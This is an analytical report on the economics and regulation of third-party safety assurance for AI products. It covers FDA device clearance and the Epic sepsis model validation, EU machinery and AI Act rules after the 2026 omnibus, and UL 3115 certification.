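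The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The agency authorised 331 of them in 2025, a record according to MedTech Dive. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* counts 1,553 authorised through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The true total is probably higher. The FDA finds entries mainly by searching its published summaries for AI terms, and it cautions in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate such devices.

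Clearance is good evidence that a device does what its maker claims on stored data, but much weaker evidence that it helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial (one that follows patients forward in time), and only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A search like this will miss some trials, but it would have to miss hundreds to change the conclusion. Lunde blames financial incentives and the reliance on predicates, among other things. Most makers seem to pay only for the evidence that the FDA asks for.

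### Updating a model without asking again

Aidoc's model is locked, meaning it does not keep learning in use. If a maker retrains a cleared model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to file again. At 112 days per review, a maker that waited for each update to clear before submitting the next would get only three through in a year. The fees would be trivial, but the delay would be a serious problem for a company that could retrain its model every month.

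A predetermined change control plan avoids these repeated filings. The maker submits the plan for review with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, describes how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update within its terms without a new filing. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) notes that most of the plans the FDA has reviewed concern machine learning.

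A plan for the CT software might, for example, allow Aidoc to retrain it on images from a new model of scanner. Aidoc could release the new version only if it scored an AUC above 0.95 on scans that the developers had never used, with no loss of accuracy on older scanners. Adding a twelfth condition would probably need a new filing, because it would change what the product is for. The FDA has not authorised a plan for this product, but it authorised one for another version of BriefCase-Triage in November 2025, when it cleared that filing in 38 days.

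These plans should increase re-testing, because they make updates easier to release and each update still has to pass the tests. They are less certain to increase paid work for outside testers, because a maker can run the tests itself and repeat them cheaply once it has the scans and software in place. Consultants may earn one large fee for writing the plan but lose several smaller ones for later filings.

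Managing the test data is a better opportunity. Developers who test many versions on the same scans and keep the best one will eventually pass by luck. If a version that is no real improvement has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty such versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent results. An outside company could keep the scans secret, replace them regularly and limit the number of attempts. It could charge for testing each update, and the maker would have a more convincing result to show the FDA and customers. But makers will only pay for this if the FDA or customers ask for it.

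### What independent testing found in Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals also use predictive models that the FDA never reviewed. The best-known example comes from Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

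In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They used criteria close to those of the federal health agencies to identify the patients who developed sepsis, then compared these cases with the scores the model had given beforehand. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

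Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

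Epic's mistake was in its definition of sepsis, not its arithmetic. As Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. The Michigan team discarded scores from after that point, since an alert is little use to a doctor who has already acted. Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but more data would not have corrected the definition. A vendor can report an accurate figure that is nearly useless to a hospital, and the hospital is unlikely to find out unless someone other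 than the vendor tests the model.

Later work made the first model look worse. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that another Michigan team tested it using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and found it no better than chance. But results varied greatly from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so at least one hospital got the performance Epic had advertised.

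Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients, and in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The comparison may slightly overstate the new model's advantage, because doctors were already seeing its alerts, which could have influenced whom they tested and treated for sepsis.

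The second version of the sepsis model still needs local testing. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Even at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients fell ill within the first hour and before a blood count was available, which was too early for the model to give a reliable score. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, but note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

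The Michigan study was very valuable to other hospitals, but they could read it for free. General tests of widely used models are therefore hard to build a business on, since each hospital has a reason to wait for another to pay. A test on a hospital's own patients is easier to sell because the results are of little use to anyone else, but each hospital must then pay the full cost.

### The plan for a national network of laboratories

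In December 2023 the medical journal *JAMA* published "A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories", a proposal by Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues. Several of them belonged to the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit body whose members include large hospital groups such as the Mayo Clinic and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Two federal officials, one from the FDA, were also co-authors.

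Under the proposal, laboratories with access to patient records would test a developer's model on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. They would report how accurate it was overall and for different groups of patients, and hospitals could compare the reports before buying. Some laboratories would also help hospitals monitor models after installation. The plan would have shared the cost of a Michigan-style study among everyone who needed it, and covered the many products that the FDA does not review.

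Under the plan, developers would pay a laboratory to evaluate their models, as in ordinary product testing, and the coalition would certify the laboratories. In October 2024 the coalition published a draft certification framework based partly on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. It also published a draft "model card", a short standard description of a product that its supporters compared to the nutrition label on food.

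Critics objected mainly to who would run the laboratories. Hospital groups with enough patient records to test other developers' models often develop and sell their own. Besides the usual conflict of interest when the assessed firm pays, a laboratory inside such a group might have to judge a competitor's product. Republican members of Congress raised this with the FDA in 2024, fearing that large companies would end up controlling smaller companies' entry to the market.

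Cost was the other worry for small firms. The FDA gives them a 75% discount on the fee for a 510(k), but private laboratories would not have had to offer one. A laboratory report would not have replaced FDA clearance, so a start-up selling software that reads scans would have paid for both. If hospitals had come to expect a report, small firms would in practice have needed one, even though the scheme was voluntary.

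To address the first objection, the coalition's draft framework required laboratories to declare conflicts of interest with the developers whose models they tested. This is a fairly weak remedy, because a hospital that learns of a conflict still cannot tell whether it affected the result. A rule against testing competitors' products would have been stronger, but might have excluded the laboratories with the best data. Supporters had a better answer to the concern about small firms. Start-ups, unlike large developers, usually cannot negotiate access to records from many hospitals, so a shared laboratory might have saved them more than it charged.

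Neither side dealt fully with the problem that Epic's model illustrates. Even if a laboratory in Atlanta had tested the second version and correctly reported an AUC of 0.90, a threshold of 37 and a false-alarm rate of 75%, a hospital in Michigan would still have needed its own test to use the model safely. National laboratories could usefully have screened out bad products and exposed misleading definitions, but they could not have replaced local testing.

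### A certificate for the hospital

There is little public sign of the national network today, and the Trump administration's health department has openly criticised the coalition. The coalition has meanwhile turned to hospitals, forming a partnership in June 2025 with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. The Joint Commission (2025) said the two would write practical guides and create a certification programme, and hoped to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. Their initial guidance, issued that September, covered AI policies, local validation and monitoring (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health*, 2025).

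The Joint Commission launched the certification, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, in June 2026. It is voluntary and does not cover individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn it. The assessors looked at its governance of AI, protection of patient data, handling of risk and bias, monitoring of AI tools, openness with patients, and staff training. The coalition published more detailed guides to accompany the programme, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. The certification already competes with a healthcare AI accreditation that URAC, another accreditor, announced in April 2025 (Healthcare Innovation, *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices,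 Certification*, 2025).

The Joint Commission's certificate, like Waymo's audits, covers procedures rather than performance, so it is much less ambitious than testing the models. It may still do some good indirectly, because a hospital that monitors its AI tools properly ought to discover a bad sepsis model. It is also much easier to sell than model testing, because the Joint Commission already sends assessors to hospitals, needs no patient records to examine a policy, and can offer much the same service to every hospital in the country.

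### Why the FDA creates more business than the hospitals do

The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025. If makers spent $200,000 per device on outside help with the study and filing, which is only a guess, the total would be about $66 million a year. This is a modest market, but it is several times larger than the likely market for robotaxi audits, and the work recurs with every new product. Sellers do not have to persuade makers that testing is worthwhile, because makers cannot sell a device without the evidence.

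Selling tests to hospitals is much harder. If a hospital uses 25 models and spends $40,000 in staff time or consultants' fees to validate each one on its own patients, the total is $1 million, and most models will need checking again after an update. A model may have come with the hospital's records software, so testing it can easily cost more than the model seemed to. Nothing changes unless the model does badly, in which case the hospital has to replace a tool that its staff already use. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives hospitals a reason to care how well a sepsis model works, but also a reason to install one quickly.

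The FDA's requirements create demand for safety assurance only for products it regulates, and mostly only until it clears them. This is why few of the many cleared devices have been tested in trials of patient outcomes. Anyone who wants to sell better evidence to device makers depends on the FDA or a large buyer to require it.

The Joint Commission may be able to influence hospitals more than the laboratories could have. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, accepts the commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment, so most hospitals take the commission's requirements very seriously. If the commission moved local validation of AI models from the voluntary certificate into ordinary accreditation, thousands of hospitals would need to buy tests or learn to run them. It has not done so, and for now a company selling local validation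 has to find hospitals that already want it.

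## European law on AI safety components in machinery

The FDA reviews most medical devices itself, but the European Union leaves much of its product review to outside organisations. Before selling certain risky products, a maker has to hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out legally required conformity assessments. Many notified bodies are testing companies such as TÜV SÜD. European law can therefore directly create customers for assessors, and amending it can reduce or eliminate that demand.

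Two laws matter for a machine whose safety depends on a learned model. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in all industries. The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the safety of machines and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. In July 2026 a set of amendments called the digital omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how the two laws interact.

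### What makes a safety component high-risk

The AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring. Makers mostly assess these systems themselves, and only biometric systems, for which BSI has an assessment scheme, may need a notified body. Other systems are high-risk under Article 6(1) if they meet two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself. That law must also require third-party conformity assessment of the product. The Act therefore mostly adds work to assessments that product law already requires, and creates few new ones.

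The omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone. A model that adjusts a robot's speed to save electricity would normally not qualify. If it also sets how fast the robot may move near people, it qualifies, even if the maker sells it as an efficiency feature. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk test in May 2026, but Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that these only clarify existing duties.

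The maker of a high-risk system must document the system, manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The maker must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. Makers of Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. For Section B products, the Act still determines which AI is high-risk, but almost none of its duties apply. The omnibus also ordered the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

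The machinery amendment was a late change. The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) named only the AI Act and an aviation law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, describes the amendment as long contentious and presented at short notice.

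### When the maker needs a notified body

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to use a notified body for six categories of product, listed in Part A. According to the European Parliament's summary, four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are new and cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", sold as separate components or inside a machine.

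A second list, Part B, includes some saws and presses, and protective devices that detect people. Makers of these products may declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, according to the minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026). European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are legally presumed to comply. Makers of machines on neither list, including most industrial robots, assess their own products.

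The meaning of "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation is not settled. Most machine-learning safety components are frozen before sale, like Aidoc's locked CT software. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) interprets the term as excluding frozen models. Intertek (2025), another testing company, argues that most machine-learning components will probably count because a model evolves during training.

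Both companies had an interest in the reading they chose. TÜV AI.Lab's reading supported its argument that the Machinery Regulation was too weak to replace the AI Act, and Intertek gains customers if more components need assessment. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but the broad one makes more sense as safety policy, because a frozen model is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning. The regulation does not apply yet, so no court has had to choose between them.

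### One sensor under both laws

Suppose a company makes a camera sensor that stops a factory machine when it detects someone approaching. The sensor detects people with a learned model, like the one in Fraunhofer's person detector. The company trains the model, freezes it, and sells the sensor to firms that build presses and robot cells.

Under the AI Act, the sensor is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Whether it is high-risk depends on whether the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment. If frozen models count as self-evolving, the sensor is in Part A and needs a notified body. If they do not, it is in Part B as a device that detects people. The maker could then declare conformity itself if harmonised standards covered the learned model. However, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that works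 on occupational risks, reports that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet. For now, the sensor needs a notified body in either case.

The meaning of "self-evolving" will matter much more once such standards exist. It already matters to a robot maker that builds its own detector into its robots, because the Part B entry covers only devices sold separately.

| Who supplies the frozen detector | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
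|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker, as a separate product | Notified body always compulsory | Notified body compulsory until harmonised standards cover the AI, then self-declaration possible |
| Robot maker, inside its own robot | Notified body always compulsory for the detector | Self-assessment, if the robot is on neither list |

On the narrow reading, two companies could use the same model for the same purpose, and only the one that sells it separately would have to pay for a third-party assessment. The robot maker's detector would probably not count as high-risk, because no law would require such an assessment for it. It could therefore be exempt from the AI requirements that the Commission has to write by 2028.

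The sensor maker can choose between several forms of assessment. In a type-examination, the notified body studies the design and tests a sample, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches the approved type. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the maker's quality management system instead. Unit verification, in which the notified body examines an individual product, suits a custom-built robot cell better than a sensor made by the thousand. After a successful assessment, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the sensor.

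Of these, type-examination brings an assessor the most repeat business, because a maker who retrains the model has changed the approved design and will often have to return to the assessor. A maker who updates its models every few months therefore has good reason to prefer full quality assurance. The assessor then relies more on the maker's own procedures, which is a weaker check on the sensor.

Under the AI Act as it stood before the omnibus, the notified body making this assessment could also have accessed the training data, demanded further tests, examined the model in some circumstances and required retraining if the data were inadequate. These powers no longer apply directly to machinery. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over includes the maker's duties but not these powers, so an assessor of machine sensors may end up with weaker rights than an assessor of medical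 software.

### How an assessor could judge the sensor

Even with full access, an assessor would have no accepted method to follow. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties from the manufacturer's side. ("Homologation" means official approval of a product type.) Two of the four authors work at ifm electronic, a German maker of industrial sensors. The paper predates the omnibus, so its account of the AI Act's role is out of date, but the technical problems have not changed.

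An assessor cannot trace a requirement, such as recognising a kneeling worker, to a particular piece of code in a learned model. The usual tests are also less reliable for such a model. An assessor might test a conventional sensor by checking that it detects a black cylinder of a specified size. This is reasonable if the sensor measures interrupted light, because it will detect anything that blocks the beam. A learned model, however, could memorise the cylinder and pass every test in the catalogue while missing real people. Locherer and colleagues expect high certification costs because the assessor has no clear and limited specification to test against.

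One proposal is an "efficient assurance argument", a safety case that an assessor can judge with limited resources. Each claim about the model must be precise enough to measure, and the assessor must be able to examine each claim and its evidence separately. Developers should begin with simple models and compact neural networks that are well understood, and reuse tools and evidence from earlier projects, so that the assessor has less to examine for each new product.

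The maker also keeps checking the claims after sale. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person detector that raises an alarm after missing someone in five successive frames, or half a second at ten frames a second.

If the model misses people in 5% of frames, independently each time, a run of five misses will start about once in 3.4 million frames (the chance per frame is 0.95 × 0.05⁵), or roughly once in 94 hours with a person in view. At a miss rate of 1%, such a run will start about once in 280,000 hours. If this alarm goes off every day, the misses are clustered, and the engineers have to find out why.

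A sensor that misses a person does not register the miss, so the maker needs another source of information, such as a laser scanner or staff who review recordings. Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring would need infrastructure at the customer's site, which may not always be possible or desirable. Many factories will not want their sensor supplier to record their workers all day.

The method is plausible, but the paper does not try it with a notified body, so it does not show that assessors would accept such an argument or that it would reduce costs. The paper also suggests that a certifier could test models on its own secret set of representative images, much as an outside tester could use secret scans for medical software. This looks easier to sell, and the same images would work for many customers and be expensive for a competitor to copy.

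### Dates, standards and assessors

The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. The omnibus delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. For about 18 months, machine makers will therefore need notified bodies to assess some machine-learning components while the AI Act's requirements for products do not yet apply.

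The Machinery Regulation has some AI rules of its own, but they apply only to self-evolving systems. A self-evolving control system must stay within defined limits, record its safety decisions and allow people to correct it. The rules include no requirements for the quality of training data comparable to those in the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine an accident that could happen in the meantime, in which a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes and the emergency brake never engages. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors or the training data were to blame, because no record exists. This is a fair criticism, although the manufacturer must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026)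 advises manufacturers that, even without harmonised standards, they must carry out a risk assessment using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

The harmonised standards are late under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the Commission's first decision citing standards under the Machinery Regulation. The omnibus gives the slow preparation of AI Act standards as one reason for its delays. It also lets machine makers rely on those standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own for AI, so makers could be using a general AI standard before one specific to machinery exists.

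Without standards on AI, more makers need a notified body, but each assessment is slow and hard to price. Good standards would make assessments cheaper and easier to repeat, but would also let makers of Part B products do without them. Assessors would therefore do best with standards on AI and a broad reading of "self-evolving", which would put more products in Part A. Makers of those products need a notified body even if they follow every standard.

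Probably few notified bodies hold a designation under the AI Act, though the exact number is unclear. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, and the omnibus cites similar delays as a reason for postponement. Germany's law implementing the Act cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026. In a statement published in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, welcomed the law and asked the government to set up designation procedures quickly.

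To avoid a bottleneck, the omnibus allows notified bodies that already assess products in Section A, such as medical devices, to assess the AI in those products too if the bodies meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it expires about six months before the duties on AI in products begin.

Machinery assessors no longer need designation under the AI Act, only under the Machinery Regulation. This makes it easier for established assessors to take on learned sensors, but it also removes a check on their competence. A body that wants to assess AI in medical images under the Act must specify the kinds of AI it covers, with a separate code for image and video systems. The omnibus creates no equivalent for machinery. Locherer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that there may be too few notified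 bodies for learned safety components. The main shortage may be of people who understand both machine safety and machine learning.

### What compliance and assessment cost

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs is from 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000 to supply. Compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

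The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated a much higher cost of up to €400,000 for a small company. That is almost exactly the top of the CEPS range plus one year of maintenance. The estimates therefore differ mainly over whether the company already has a quality management system. A maker of safety sensors very likely does, because the usual safety standards for electronics require one, but it would have to extend the system to cover training data and models.

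The Commission's verification figure of €7,500 looks far too low for a person detector. It buys five days of an assessor's time at €1,500 a day. If the sensor may miss no more than one approach in 10,000, the assessor would need 30,000 approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, by the same 3/*p* rule that applies to robotaxis. Staging one approach a minute would take 500 hours, or about 62 working days, and cost roughly €94,000 for one tester. Reusing recorded images would make later tests cheaper, but only as long as the developer never sees them.

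The 2021 figures are estimates for an average AI system under the original AI Act. The €94,000 is the estimated cost of one demanding test, and an assessor might accept less testing if the rest of the safety case were strong or the machine had a second safeguard. None of these estimates is a price for assessment under the Machinery Regulation.

### A market for assessors and a burden for small makers

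These rules should create a market for safety assurance, because a sensor maker that needs a notified body cannot sell its product on its own engineers' judgment alone. Robotaxi operators and hospitals, by contrast, can mostly decline to buy outside review. The maker also needs help collecting data, writing the safety case and preparing documents before the formal assessment. A company can start selling this help while the meaning of "self-evolving" is still unsettled.

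The market is probably small, however. A machine builder that buys an already assessed sensor does not need a separate assessment of its learned model, so demand depends on the number of sensor designs rather than machines. If makers brought 200 learned safety components a year to notified bodies and paid €100,000 for each, they would spend €20 million a year. Both numbers are guesses, but the total would have to be several times larger to matter much to the biggest testing companies.

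Fixed costs fall hardest on small makers. A €94,000 test adds about €9 to the price of each sensor for a company that sells 10,000, and more than €300 for one that sells 300. Locherer and colleagues expect large companies to recover the cost of approved tools and methods over time, but warn that smaller ones may face serious problems with cost and labour. The omnibus offers small firms simpler documents under the AI Act, but machine makers will benefit only if the Commission includes the same concession in its new machinery requirements.

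Manufacturers argued that machinery should move out of Section A because of the burden of assessment. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, says that the move avoids costly double testing of industrial robots. This overstates the problem, because the original Act already made the AI requirements part of the assessment under machinery law. A maker would have faced two sets of requirements but normally one procedure. Meeting both sets would still have taken more work, and the saving now depends on how closely the Commission copies the old duties. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the omnibus as a whole gained time without fixing excessive demands on high-risk AI.

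The testing industry opposed the move. *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), an open letter from the TÜV-Verband, the testing company DEKRA and campaign groups including AlgorithmWatch, warned that separate rules for each industry would increase costs and legal uncertainty. TÜV AI.Lab predicted that a broader proposal from the European Parliament, which included no binding duty to write replacement rules, would leave a regulatory gap of five to ten years even in the best case. The final law sets a deadline of August 2028 for the replacement rules on machinery, so the gap there should be much shorter if the Commission meets it.

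Delay is still expensive for companies that prepared early. Five TÜV companies founded TÜV AI.Lab in 2023 to turn the expected legal requirements into measurable criteria and test methods. A team of twenty specialists at €100,000 each costs €2 million for every year it waits for customers. A large testing company can give these specialists other work, as TÜV SÜD could with its audits for Waymo. A start-up that hired them to assess AI under the Act has fewer alternatives, and its investors may not wait until 2028.

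The delay also helps makers avoid assessment altogether for some products that remain in Section A. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives makers an incentive to launch early and avoid significant design changes, although many will want to update their models.

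The postponement did not move the start of the Machinery Regulation, so machinery assessors have a firmer date to plan for. Assessors who prepared for medical AI face more uncertainty. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that a separate reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements too. Notified bodies would still assess many of those devices under medical law, but they could lose the extra AI work they have been hiring for.

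## Voluntary certification and testing: UL 3115 and Singapore's pilot

Testing companies also sell AI certificates and tests that no law requires, because an assessor that relies on European law for its customers can lose them when the law changes. Some buyers want to prepare for a legal duty they expect later. In November 2025, TÜV SÜD (2025) announced voluntary certificates for manufacturers who want an independent check against the AI Act before the compulsory procedure. The digital omnibus has probably made such early checks less urgent by postponing the main deadlines.

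Other buyers want a mark that helps them sell. If a certificate costs $50,000 and a large contract brings a profit of $500,000, the certificate pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning one such contract by ten percentage points. This is true even if the assessment was not thorough, as long as the certificate impresses the customer. A legal requirement sets a minimum for what the assessor must check, but in a voluntary scheme the assessor chooses what to check and has to find makers who will pay for it.

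### What UL 3115 covers

UL Solutions is a listed American testing company from the same family of organisations as the publisher of UL 4600, the safety case standard for autonomous products. According to its annual report for 2025, its mark has appeared on billions of products (UL Solutions, 2026). On 31 October 2025 it published UL 3115, a set of safety requirements for products that contain AI, and three days later it announced a certification service based on them (UL Solutions, 2025).

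UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria that UL wrote itself because no established UL standard existed for the technology. UL can revise an outline quickly, which is useful in a field that changes every few months. But the company selling the certificate also sets the requirements for getting one, and easier requirements would bring in more customers in the short run. UL's main reason to keep them strict is the value of its mark, which it would damage by certifying products that later hurt people.

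The outline applies to almost any product with AI in it. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* lists topics including robustness, risk management, transparency, data handling, human oversight, and documentation and accountability over the product's life. The launch announcement adds privacy, fairness and freedom from bias. UL intends manufacturers to use UL 3115 alongside existing product standards. For a robot vacuum cleaner, an ordinary electrical standard would cover shocks and battery fires, while UL 3115 would cover the learned software that steers it. Somebody still has to consider the two together, since the software might keep driving a motor that is already too hot.

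This arrangement suits UL commercially because it can offer a second assessment to manufacturers who already come to it for the first. But a scheme that covers both vacuum cleaners and power systems can hardly set one acceptable failure rate, so UL judges whether a product has appropriate safety measures for its intended use and level of risk. That judgment depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes the intended use and how hard the assessor questions the description.

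UL Solutions (2026) awarded the first two certificates in March 2026. One went to Qcells, an energy company, for an AI agent in its energy management system for data centres. The agent forecasts power generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates on-site equipment, and advises the operators. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which connects a building's sensors, cooling and other systems so that staff can monitor them in one place and automate some of the controls. UL said that it had confirmed both systems' robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability, and that both had safeguards to preserve human oversight.

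Both companies sell to professional buyers and presented the certificate as a reason to buy. Omniconn's chairman said it gives customers "greater confidence", and Qcells called it a credible path to scale.

### Certification from documents alone

In its March announcement, UL called the programme a "safety testing service". But two months later the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that UL was delivering the service "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers send UL documents that show how they built their systems. In the same interview, Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless he meant that UL reads the results of the maker's own tests.

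That was the case in May 2026. In June, UL's services page described an assessment focused on "requirements and evidence", which is consistent with document review. UL has laboratories and may have added tests since then, so a buyer should ask what UL did for the particular certificate.

Reading documents can uncover serious faults. Suppose the Qcells agent could decide when to draw on a data centre's batteries. If it emptied them just before a power cut, the site would have no reserve. A reviewer could check the design documents to see whether a separate controller always keeps back 30% of the charge, whatever the agent recommends. Bloomfield and Rushby favour simple guards of this sort, and this one may matter more than the accuracy of the forecasts. But the reviewer would have to trust the maker about whether the controller works as described and how often it intervenes.

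The value of a certificate to a buyer depends mainly on how many unsafe products would also have earned it, and less on how many safe ones pass. Suppose 1,000 products apply and half are adequately safe. A document review passes 95% of the safe ones, but also 70% of the unsafe ones, because their makers write good documents. It then certifies 825 products, of which 475, or 58%, are safe. That is little better than the 50% chance a buyer would have had by picking at random. If testing reduced the share of unsafe products that pass to 20%, the assessor would certify 575 products, and 83% of them would be safe. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for UL 3115.

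The review may also be useful before a maker applies for it. A maker that has to write down who can switch the system off, and what happens when data are missing, may discover that it has no answer. Buyers benefit somewhat from that discovery even if UL never reviews the product.

A UL 3115 certificate applies to one version of a product, in one use, at one time. Slone says that certification "does not imply the technology is risk-free or permanently approved". If the maker updates a certified product every month, a customer who installs the latest version a year after certification will be running software twelve releases newer than the one UL reviewed. The certificate also does not cover using a cooling system in a hospital's operating theatres if the maker described its use in an office block.

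UL stresses monitoring and recertification for this reason, and recertification would bring it regular income. But where certification is voluntary, makers can decline to pay for it. Something like the FDA's change control plans would help, but somebody would have to run the tests.

The UL mark on an AI product is easy to misunderstand because people know it from electrical goods. UL has laboratories at 87 locations, and a customer who sees the mark will naturally assume that one of them tried to make the product fail.

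### A very small part of UL's business

UL does not disclose its income from AI certification or from testing data-centre equipment, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Its total revenue was $823 million in the third quarter of 2026 and $3.19 billion over twelve months, according to FinancialContent's *UL Solutions’s (NYSE:ULS) Q3 2026 sales top estimates* (2026). UL has more than 80,000 customers, so its twelve-month revenue averages about $40,000 per customer.

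If UL charged $50,000 for each of its first two AI certificates, which is a guess, it earned $100,000 from them, about what the whole company takes in every 15 minutes. UL's quarterly revenue rose by about $40 million from a year earlier. At the same assumed price, UL would have to sell about 800 AI certificates a quarter to produce an increase of that size.

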